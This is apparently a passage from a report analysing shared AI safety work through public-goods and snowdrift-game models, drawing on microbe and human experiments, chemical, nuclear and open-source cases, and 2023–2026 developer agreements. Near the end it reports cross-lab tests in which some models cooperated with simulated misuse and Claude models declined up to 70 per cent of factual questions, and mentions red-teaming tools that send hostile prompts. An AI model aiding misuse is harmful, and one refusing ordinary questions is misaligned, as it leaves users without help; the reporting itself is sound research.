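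Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's best-known result is that redistributing money between contributors doesn't change the total they contribute. If $10 million moves from the largest developer to the middle one, their contributions become $30 million and $20 million, and the total is still $50 million, because the middle developer contributes exactly as much more as the largest contributes less. A government therefore could not increase safety work by shifting money between two contributors.

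Larger transfers can change who contributes. If $20 million moves from the middle developer to the largest, the middle one has $40 million left and stops contributing, while the largest gives $55 million. Total contributions rise, even though wealth has become more unequal.

Faias and colleagues describe a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler that transfers from non-contributors can benefit everyone. Suppose one developer has $100 million and 11 others have $20 million each. The large developer contributes $50 million and the others nothing. If each small developer pays the large one $1 million, the large one's contribution rises to $55.5 million. A small developer's payoff, the product of its own remaining money and the shared total, rises from 20 × 50 = 1,000 to 19 × 55.5 = 1,054.5. If only one small developer paid, its payoff would fall to 19 × 50.5 = 959.5, so the small developers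 would have to agree to pay together.

The economist James Andreoni showed that, in the model, the share of participants who contribute shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Faias and colleagues add that in a large group only the richest participant contributes. Andreoni saw this as a reason to doubt the model, because charities such as the American Red Cross have many donors. Donors may value the act of giving as well as its result. For a company, the closest equivalent is the credit that customers, recruits or regulators give it only if it contributes itself.

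A dozen developers are too few for the extreme forecast, but modest differences between them could still have large effects in the snowdrift game. If two developers share one pool with the accelerating curves, and one gains 20 per cent more from the shared work than before while the other gains 20 per cent less, their contributions settle at 0.82 and 0.18 instead of 0.5 each. Such a difference might arise because one has many more customers to protect. The developer that gains more then gets one and a half times as much from the shared work as its partner, and contributes more than four times as much.

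Unlike the split that decelerating costs produce, this gap stops growing, and it would close if the two developers came to have equal stakes. With decelerating costs, two developers could stay divided even after any original difference between them had disappeared. An observer could confuse the two patterns, and to tell them apart we would need to know whether contributions follow changes in size. If a developer that doubles its share of customers also does more shared work, and a shrinking one does less, unequal stakes explain the pattern better.

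### Promises and repeated dealing

Developers that choose deliberately can also look ahead. Companies that meet every year can make their next contribution depend on what the others contributed last time, whereas the calculations above assume that each developer takes the others' contributions as given.

The simplest arrangement is to take turns. In the merging example, two developers that alternate between full contribution and none each earn 1.7 one year and 5.3 the next, or 3.5 on average, compared with 3.25 if both always contribute 0.5. Neither gains by deviating in any one year, because full contribution and none are best replies to each other. The developers need only a shared understanding of whose turn it is. Taking turns suits work that a developer can hand over, such as building next year's tests, but fails if the contributor has to rebuild its team each time.

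Two developers could do better still if both contributed 0.81, which would earn them 3.81 each. But each would then be tempted to contribute nothing and earn 4.56. Whether an agreement to contribute 0.81 lasts depends on what happens after one developer breaks it. If that developer then became the permanent contributor, it would earn only 1.7 a year, so it would keep to the agreement as long as it valued next year's payoff at 26 per cent or more of this year's. If it became the permanent free-rider, it would earn 5.3 a year, more than under the agreement, so it would have no reason to keep to it.

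With decelerating costs, the threat to end an agreement deters a developer only if that developer expects to be left with the safety work. The smaller of two companies may be confident that the larger one will do the work, because a large developer with the most to lose from an accident cannot credibly threaten to stop testing.

This problem disappears when costs accelerate, because both developers return to the same level after a breach. Under the best agreement, both contribute 0.74 and each earns 3.64 a year. A developer that broke it would earn 3.99 in the first year and 3.25 a year after that. The agreement holds if developers value a payoff next year at least 48 per cent as much as the same payoff this year. With 12 developers in one pool, the threshold is 28 per cent, because each contributes so little that it saves little by withholding.

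Most companies value a dollar of income next year at far more than half a dollar now. AI developers may be an exception if they expect the market to be decided soon, since a company that thinks it will either win or disappear within two years has little reason to keep an agreement going beyond that.

A conditional promise can raise contributions even if the developers don't expect to interact for long. If one developer promises to match the other's contribution unit for unit, the other's payoff from contributing x becomes B(2x) − C(x), and in the merging example the other developer will choose 0.81, the best common level. Faias and colleagues cite a 2019 result that small matching grants always make everyone better off when all participants are contributors. But the promise has to be binding, because once the partner has contributed 0.81, the developer that promised would earn more by giving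 nothing. A partner might therefore want a third party to hold the matching money before it contributes.

Developers could also share costs. Faias and colleagues report that Hal Varian found two contributors both do better if each subsidises the other's work. Suppose that two developers in the merging example each pay half of whatever the other spends. One then settles at full contribution and the other at 0.54. The pair still saves by concentrating the work, but they bear the same cost, so each earns 3.85, the highest average the pair can reach.

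All of these arrangements require developers to see what others contribute. A published test is easy to observe, but its cost is not, and a developer has reason to overstate that cost if a rival is paying half. Staff time and access to unreleased models are harder to check from outside. Promises to publish tests are therefore easier to enforce than promises by a company to examine its own models thoroughly.

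## Has either outcome been seen in experiments or in other industries?

The forecasts so far come from equations and simulations. Experiments with microbes and people have tested parts of them, and a few industries have done joint safety work long enough to show who contributed.

### Yeast that share sugar

The best-known laboratory snowdrift game uses the yeast described earlier. In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) mixed cells that make the sugar-digesting enzyme with "cheats" that lack the gene for it. About 99 per cent of the digested sugar drifts away to other cells, and the producer keeps the rest. When producers are rare, food is scarce enough that the extra 1 per cent lets them outgrow the cheats. When producers are common, all the cells have plenty of food, and making the enzyme causes producers to grow more slowly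 than cheats. The two types therefore coexisted, and their shares moved towards the same mix whether producers started out rare or common.

This confirms the prediction for the two-choice game. It does not show how contributors and free-riders arise, because the researchers supplied both types, and cheats without the gene could not evolve to produce a moderate amount.

The balance between contributors and free-riders can also shift over time. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, started six cultures with equal numbers of producers and cheats. Producers fell to about 30 per cent of the cells after one day, but made up about 70 per cent after 200 generations. They probably recovered because they kept more of what they made, since producers in all six cultures had gained extra copies of genes that probably help them take up sugar.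 When the researchers supplied sugar that needed no digesting, producers gained little or nothing over the cheats.

A small private advantage could have a similar effect on developers. In the splitting example, half of the developers contribute fully once the split is complete. If each full contributor received a private bonus of 0.56, about an eighth of what the first full contribution is worth to each partner, the stable share of full contributors would rise to 70 per cent. Early access to the shared tests might be such a bonus.

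Yeast is a less certain guide to what happens outside the laboratory. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 wild strains and found that all of them made the enzyme. They suggest that differences in production between yeast populations may reflect the local supply of the sugar it breaks down rather than cheating.

A mixture of contributors and free-riders can also be good for the group. *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) found that yeast grew best overall when some of the cells were cheats. In both the splitting and merging examples, by contrast, if developers can only contribute fully or not at all, each additional full contributor raises the average payoff, so it is highest when all of them contribute.

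### Splits from a uniform start

No experiment appears to have tracked a population of equal contributors as it reached a moderate level of contribution and then split in small steps into full contributors and free-riders. The closest case is the fungus experiment in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016). The threads of this fungus can fuse into one colony, whose body supports the spores of every member. A member contributes by helping to build the body, and cheats by building less and taking a larger share of the spores.

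The researchers grew eight cultures from a normal strain and eight from a strain that could not fuse. After 31 rounds of growth, spore production had fallen to about a third of its original level in the cultures that could fuse but had not changed significantly in the others. Each of the eight cultures that could fuse contained a type that, on its own, still produced about as many spores as the original strain, and at least one type that produced far fewer. Ten rounds later, seven of the eight still had both kinds.

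In one culture that the researchers tested closely, cheats had an advantage only while they were rare, as in a snowdrift game. In another, they always had the advantage and took over.

A uniform population had therefore split into lasting contributors and cheats, but not by branching. The contributors stayed near their original level, and the cheats did not descend from a population that had first settled at a middle level. When the researchers crossed cheats with the original strain, half the offspring cheated, which points to a single mutation with a large effect. The researchers identified types by how their colonies looked, so they would have missed small differences in contribution.

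Bacteria give a similar result. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases a molecule that collects iron, and neighbouring cells can use the iron too. In *Wider Access to Genotypic Space Facilitates Loss of Cooperation*, non-producing cheats arose within about 200 generations in cultures that began with only producers. They appeared earlier and became more common in a strain with a high mutation rate. The researchers looked for white colonies, which suggest that production has stopped, so they could not have detected a gradual split either.

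Gradual splits may be hard to find in microbes because a single mutation can stop production. Companies can also stop contributing in one step, so the microbe experiments are more relevant to a developer that closes its testing team than to one that trims its budget each year.

The evidence for branching is better in traits other than contribution. In *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli*, Herron and Doebeli (2013) studied bacteria that had evolved for more than 1,000 generations on two foods, glucose and acetate. Each population began as a single genetic type and divided into two. One grew faster on glucose but was slow to switch to acetate, and the other switched quickly.

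In frozen samples from three populations, mutations linked to the slow-switching type spread first and reached more than 65 per cent of each population by generation 342. This probably left more acetate uneaten, and mutations linked to fast switching then became common. According to *Can You Sequence Ecology?*, a commentary on the work, both types emerged in all ten populations of the wider experiment, and each could spread when rare. In a separate long-running experiment described in *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, 9 of 12 populations divided into two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations.

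These results show that identical individuals in one well-mixed population can repeatedly split into two lasting types. But the bacteria specialised in different foods, and neither type was simply free-riding on the other. In at least two of the populations, one or two mutations were enough to produce the slow-switching type, so the evolutionary steps were larger than those in the model.

### Low contributors that stay low

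Experiments on merging are even scarcer. *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* tested whether low contributors can recover. The researchers started with two strains that made less than the normal amount of the iron-collecting molecule. One made about 17 to 28 per cent of that amount and the other 60 to 83 per cent, depending on how they grew. The researchers let the strains evolve for about 200 generations in six environments, then examined 720 samples. Production had risen considerably in five, and had fallen much further or stopped in 29.

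The two strains evolved separately, so the experiment did not test whether high and low contributors converge. It does suggest that contributions can be harder to restore than to reduce, whereas the model assumes that increases and decreases are equally likely. Similarly, a company can close a testing team faster than it can rebuild one.

Contributions can also disappear, causing the whole population to collapse. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew *Pseudomonas* on food that the cells could digest only with a shared enzyme. Populations of only enzyme producers stayed dense, but those with cheats, which used the enzyme without making it, could collapse. Unlike contributors in a snowdrift game, the producers could not persist alongside the cheats, even though the whole population depended on them.

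### Snowdrift games between people

Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, had 96 students play in fixed, anonymous pairs. Half the pairs played the prisoner's dilemma and half played the snowdrift game, each for 12 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. The table gives a player's payoff in each round.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
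|---|---|---|
| The player free-rides and the partner contributes | 400 | 300 |
| Both contribute | 300 | 200 |
| The player contributes and the partner free-rides | −100 | 100 |
| Neither contributes | 0 | 0 |

Students contributed 48 per cent of the time in the snowdrift game, close to the 50 per cent given by the formula for the stable mix, 100/(100 + 100). In the prisoner's dilemma they contributed 29 per cent of the time, well above the formula's prediction of zero.

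An average of 48 per cent could mean that everyone contributes about half the time, or that half the group always contributes and half never does. Other figures in the study suggest the first. In the snowdrift game, a pair earns 400 in total each round if at least one partner contributes, and nothing otherwise. Players earned about 1,740 each over the 12 rounds, so neither partner contributed in about 27 per cent of rounds. That would never have happened if each pair had consisted of a permanent contributor and a permanent free-rider.

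The results also don't fit a mix of permanent contributors and free-riders who met at random. In that case, about a quarter of the pairs would have contributed in every round and another quarter in none. The pairs were much more alike than that, with a standard deviation between them of only about 10 percentage points. This is close to what one would get if every student tossed a coin in each round.

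This is evidence against a split within 12 rounds, but only weak evidence for a stable moderate level. The students could not make a half-sized contribution, so their "level" was really how often they contributed fully, and the model does not predict whether players stay alike in that case. They also saw only their own partner's choices, so they could not copy the most successful player in the room.

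The prizes may also have affected behaviour. The four highest earners in each game received 40, 30, 20 and 10 Swiss francs, and the other students received nothing for their results. Students therefore had reason to care about their rank, much as developers do if they compare themselves with rivals.

### Matching what others give

Experiments that let people choose how much to give usually use a common pool like the one described at the start. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked subjects how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About a third were free-riders, and half were "conditional cooperators", who gave more when others gave more.

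The pattern has held up well in replications. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 of them, covering more than 7,000 individual observations, and again found that conditional cooperators were the most common type and that free-riding was frequent. A replication in Russia, listed in FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different distribution of the other types.

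Contributions in these experiments cluster at zero, with no comparable cluster at the full amount. Free-riders and conditional cooperators made up about five-sixths of Fischbacher and colleagues' subjects, so at most about one in six could have given everything regardless of what others did. Most people's contributions depended on the group they were in.

Such people behave differently from players in the snowdrift game, who gain by doing less when others do more. Suppose that four of 12 developers never contribute and the other eight match the average of their 11 rivals. If the eight start at 0.5, the average they see is 0.32, so they drop to that level. The next average they see is 0.20, and after five rounds they contribute only 0.05. A few free-riders bring everyone down to nearly the same low level, whereas in the snowdrift model the others would make up for them.

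It is unclear how far this carries over to companies. About half of subjects also match the contributions of computer players, when nobody else can benefit, so some of the matching may come from misunderstanding the game. A company that has studied its incentives might match less. But a safety team may find it hard to defend its budget if rivals spend nothing, whatever the company's incentives are.

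### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when safety slows them down. Participants recruited online each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

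The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared the prize if they were level. But a winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The game strongly rewards being slightly less safe than a rival. In a race of nine rounds, two companies that always play Safe earn 59 points each. If one plays Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, its chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so its expected payoff rises to about 99.

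Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants played Unsafe no less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

The researchers then explored what did predict unsafe choices, and the clearest predictor was the opponent's previous move. When a participant had just played Safe and the race was level, the odds of playing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

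The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. After a participant had played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, if anything. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not establish cause and effect.

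The experiment is only indirect evidence about shared safety work. A Safe choice protected only the player who made it, and players could not choose a moderate level within a round. Still, opponents tended to become more alike, as with conditional cooperation.

People may also copy successful strategies only weakly. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the race, in which players copy strategies that earn more. If players respond strongly to payoffs, the model predicts unsafe play in 98 per cent of choices when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but in only 2 per cent when it is 90 per cent. Human players showed no such drop. The model fitted their behaviour best when the response was very weak, with a player having only a 52.5 per cent chance of copying someone who had earned 10 points more. If companies respond as weakly, chance will matter more than the benefit and cost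 curves, especially in a small industry.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race and compared them with the human participants. The table shows how often some of the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
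| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People averaged 56 per cent, but their individual rates were spread across almost the whole range from never to always, with neither one common level nor two clear groups. Most of the models kept to a narrow band. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns, people produced all 11, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

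If developers let AI systems make such decisions, two companies using the same model might behave almost identically, and an industry could appear divided because its members used different models. That division would be weak evidence about the companies' costs and benefits.

Small changes to the instructions could matter as much as the choice of model. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano normally took more risks when last (33 per cent unsafe) than when leading (20 per cent). When its instructions described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it took more risks when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

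The models may not have understood the game well enough for these choices to count as strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and instructions they tested.

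### The chemical industry

Industries provide a more realistic test than experiments, since companies can contribute any amount and keep contributing for decades. But nobody controls their incentives, and outsiders rarely see what each company spends.

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies worried that an accident at any one of them could discredit them all. In the late 1980s, the US industry association launched the Responsible Care programme and made participation a condition of membership. Companies agreed to follow shared principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the programme's early years, no outsiders inspected the companies, and those that did little faced no real penalty.

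King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using the pollution figures that plants must report to the US government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

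Later work by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found that the programme did not reduce pollution. But in a separate study, they estimated that it made accidents at members' plants about 70 per cent less likely. The difference makes sense if companies do more when they keep more of the benefit. An explosion destroys the owner's plant and injures its staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

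These studies compare averages, so they cannot show whether members converged or split into high and low contributors. They do show that membership is a poor measure of contribution, since every member had made the same promise and a free-rider could make it too.

### Nuclear operators

US nuclear operators chose a stricter arrangement after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a US commercial reactor belongs to it. Members pay dues and lend experienced staff to teams that inspect one another's plants. INPO grades each plant and tells the companies' chief executives how the others did, but does not publish the grades.

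The political scientist Joseph Rees described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, which puts them close to the weakest-link case. A chief executive whose plant got a poor grade had to face peers who felt threatened by it. The industry's insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

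The sanctions could be more severe. The government shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO, which had criticised the plant for years, then told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and its top executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns across the industry became much rarer during the 1980s, which suggests that the weaker plants improved. Government regulation also became stricter in that period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The members' contributions also don't show whether the snowdrift model's predictions would hold without enforcement, because the operators used dues, inspections and pressure to keep contributions up.

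Two conditions made this easier than it would be for AI developers. Most operators were utilities with their own local markets, so sharing what they knew did not help a rival win their customers. A government regulator could also close a plant.

Milder sanctions are sometimes enough. *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) reports a series of snowdrift experiments in which players could punish each other. Severe punishment was not necessarily more effective than mild punishment, even when both cost the punisher the same. It was clearly better only when cooperation would have been very unlikely without any sanction. Mild pressure may therefore be enough for testing that developers already have some reason to do, while work that mainly protects outsiders may need stronger pressure.

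### Software that everyone used

OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts internet traffic, is more like a published safety test because anyone can use it without contributing. By 2014 a large share of the world's websites relied on it, including those of some of the richest technology companies, but the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

In April 2014, researchers revealed a flaw called Heartbleed in a widely used open-source program. The flaw let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Within weeks the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, set up a fund for neglected open-source programs. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, each promised $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total.

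Before the flaw came to light, nearly every user was a free-rider, although a single large company could easily have paid for several developers. The benefit may have looked small while nothing had gone wrong. Each company may also have assumed that someone else was checking the code.

The companies then contributed equal amounts, as the fund had asked, even though their sizes differed greatly. This resembles the common level that the merging example predicts, but the companies did not reach it through small adjustments. The amount was also trivial for all of them, so it is weak evidence of how they would share a cost that competed with spending on their own products. Companies that stayed out faced no sanction, and thousands of them went on using OpenSSL without paying.

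## What do AI developers contribute to shared safety work now?

AI developers began to organise joint safety work in 2023 and announced many of their current plans in the second half of 2026. Their announcements show which companies have joined each arrangement, but rarely how much money, staff time or computing power each company puts in, which is what the model's contribution level measures.

### The Frontier Model Forum

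Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for safety research and common practices, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as tests for biological risks, and any developer can use these reports without joining. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about security flaws and threats. Only members receive these warnings, although a member could still learn more from the others than it tells them.

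In October 2023 the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for outside researchers. The announcement didn't give each donor's share, so we can't tell whether the founders paid equal amounts. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure. Ten million dollars is at most 0.01 per cent of that. Like the fund that followed Heartbleed, the AI Safety Fund is weak evidence of how the companies would share a cost large enough to matter to them.

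### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards for the tests, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own Claude models. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more errors.

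Each company learned something about its own models from tests the other had built. This is modest evidence that different developers' tests overlap less than standard question-and-answer tests do, and therefore that returns on joint testing diminish more slowly.

Cross-testing is also harder to free-ride on than a published test. A developer that refuses to open its models to a rival, or to test the rival's, gets no report on its own. This makes the exchange more like a trade and gives both sides a reason to contribute similar amounts. Outsiders can still read the published results and reuse the methods.

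Commercial rivalry did not stop this exchange. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking the terms of use, but said it would keep access open for safety testing.

The cooperation has since widened. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He considered this work more important than first obtaining an antitrust exemption.

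Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, went further and proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies let rivals test their models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. With xAI, that would be up to nine developers. If all nine tested one another's models, one round would take 72 tests, whereas a shared testing body could test each model once.

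### A planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared body, though its main task would be to set standards. The talks grew out of a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which proposed an organisation like FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

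*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the planned body, whose name is still tentative. The authority would probably set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. As of late September, the companies had not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

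It is also unclear who would pay for an AI authority. FINRA charges its members fees, and US law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. An AI authority could charge fees too, but without a similar law, a developer could avoid them by not joining.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Donald Trump. Under its main terms, as quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, each company agrees to set up "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.

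The accord contains no penalties, and at first it contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The companies have not set a date for completing an audit.

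Most of this is not shared safety work. A company's own controls, auditor and board committee mainly protect that company. Other developers benefit if the company publishes the auditor's findings, or if the audit prevents an accident that would have discredited the whole industry.

Signing probably required little new effort from the six companies, because they had already taken or promised some of the steps. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, conceived the accord and circulated the draft. Zuckerberg described it as an accord "that the whole industry could come to". An agreement that even the most reluctant company will accept cannot require much more than that company would do anyway.

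Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for a law that would require governments to test the most advanced models before release, so not signing does not show that the company wants less testing.

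### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

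This agreement comes much closer to shared safety work than the White House accord does. The signers commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, testing tools and results. According to The Next Web, the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

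A public repository is also easy to free-ride on. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and the Chinese developers were not among the first signers, but all of them could use the repository. The standard format gives companies more reason to join when others do, as in a stag hunt. The declaration remains open to new signers, so the list may change.

### Evaluators inside companies

The METR team at Anthropic is an example of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter cites calls for embedded evaluators by the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX.

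The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should:

- be independent, with no payment that depends on their findings
- come from several organisations with different expertise
- be free to publish, apart from limited and temporary redactions
- have protection from retaliation, including loss of funding
- have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors

The third condition largely determines whether embedding is shared safety work. Other developers can look for the same faults in their own models if evaluators can publish their methods and findings, but most of the benefit stays with the company if evaluators report only to its management. The letter lists three early adopters of a standard with similar terms, all of them evaluation organisations rather than AI developers.

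OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a proposed US law that would require the leading developers to embed outside evaluators. A company that expects to admit evaluators anyway has a reason to back such a law, because its rivals would then carry the same burden.

Developers can also let governments test their models. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Participation in this, too, is voluntary.

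### Who has joined what

The table shows which of 12 developers have joined each of the four arrangements. It counts the founders of the planned standards body as members.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum (2024) | Standards body | White House accord | Paris Call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
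| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Cohere | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Mistral AI | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | 0 |

The number of arrangements each developer has joined falls gradually from four to zero, with no gap between a high group and a low group. Developers that have joined one arrangement also tend to have joined others. The six possible pairs of arrangements have 17 members in common, counting a developer once for each pair it belongs to, compared with about 12 if each arrangement had drawn its members at random. So the developers do not seem to be dividing the work by each joining a different arrangement.

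These totals are crude because they count a one-page pledge the same as years of joint research. They also depend on which developers the table includes. If it included the Paris Call's five other corporate signers, ten of the 17 companies would have a total of one.

### What developers provide

Actual contributions show a different pattern. The next table gives well-known examples for ten of the developers. A dash means that the table has no example, though the developer may still contribute.

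| Developer | Money | Model access | Published safety tools | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founding donor to the AI Safety Fund | METR team inside the company | Petri | Auditor due by 31 December |
| OpenAI | Founding donor; computing credits for METR | Anthropic's tests in 2025 | Evals | Auditor due by 31 December |
| Google | Founding donor | Outside testers, including AISI | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Auditor due by 31 December |
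| Microsoft | Founding donor | – | PyRIT | Promised in the Paris Call |
| Meta | – | Open weights (Llama) | CyberSecEval | Auditor due by 31 December |
| Nvidia | – | Open weights (Nemotron) | garak | Auditor due by 31 December |
| xAI | – | Open weights (older Grok models) | – | Auditor due by 31 December |
| Mistral AI | – | Open weights (many models) | – | Promised in the Paris Call |
| Alibaba | – | Open weights (Qwen) | Qwen3Guard | – |
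| DeepSeek | – | Open weights (main models) | – | – |

The table has no column for staff time because developers do not seem to report how much of it goes to shared work. Most amounts of money are also missing. The main exception is OpenAI's gift of computing credits to METR, which went towards investigating OpenAI's own incident.

At least seven of the ten developers have published safety tools, so the supply is less concentrated than one would expect if developers relied on rivals to build them. Several tools do similar jobs. For example, Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's garak both send hostile prompts to a model and record how it responds. This is probably because companies build such software for their own products first. Publishing it afterwards takes little extra work and can attract users and recruits, so these contributions are partly a by-product of work the companies would have done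 anyway.

Open weights are harder to classify, because the same release can contribute a lot to safety research and create a new risk for everyone else. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and publishing them lets anyone run and study the model. Much safety research by outsiders depends on such models, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have a total of zero in the first table, supply some of the most widely used. But users can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are published.

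### What company ratings show

A second measure is the AI Safety Index, produced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. The institute asks independent experts to grade developers on areas including risk assessments, safety policies, governance and openness. The table shows the overall scores in the two 2025 editions, on a scale where a D is worth 1 and an A is worth 4.

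| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 |

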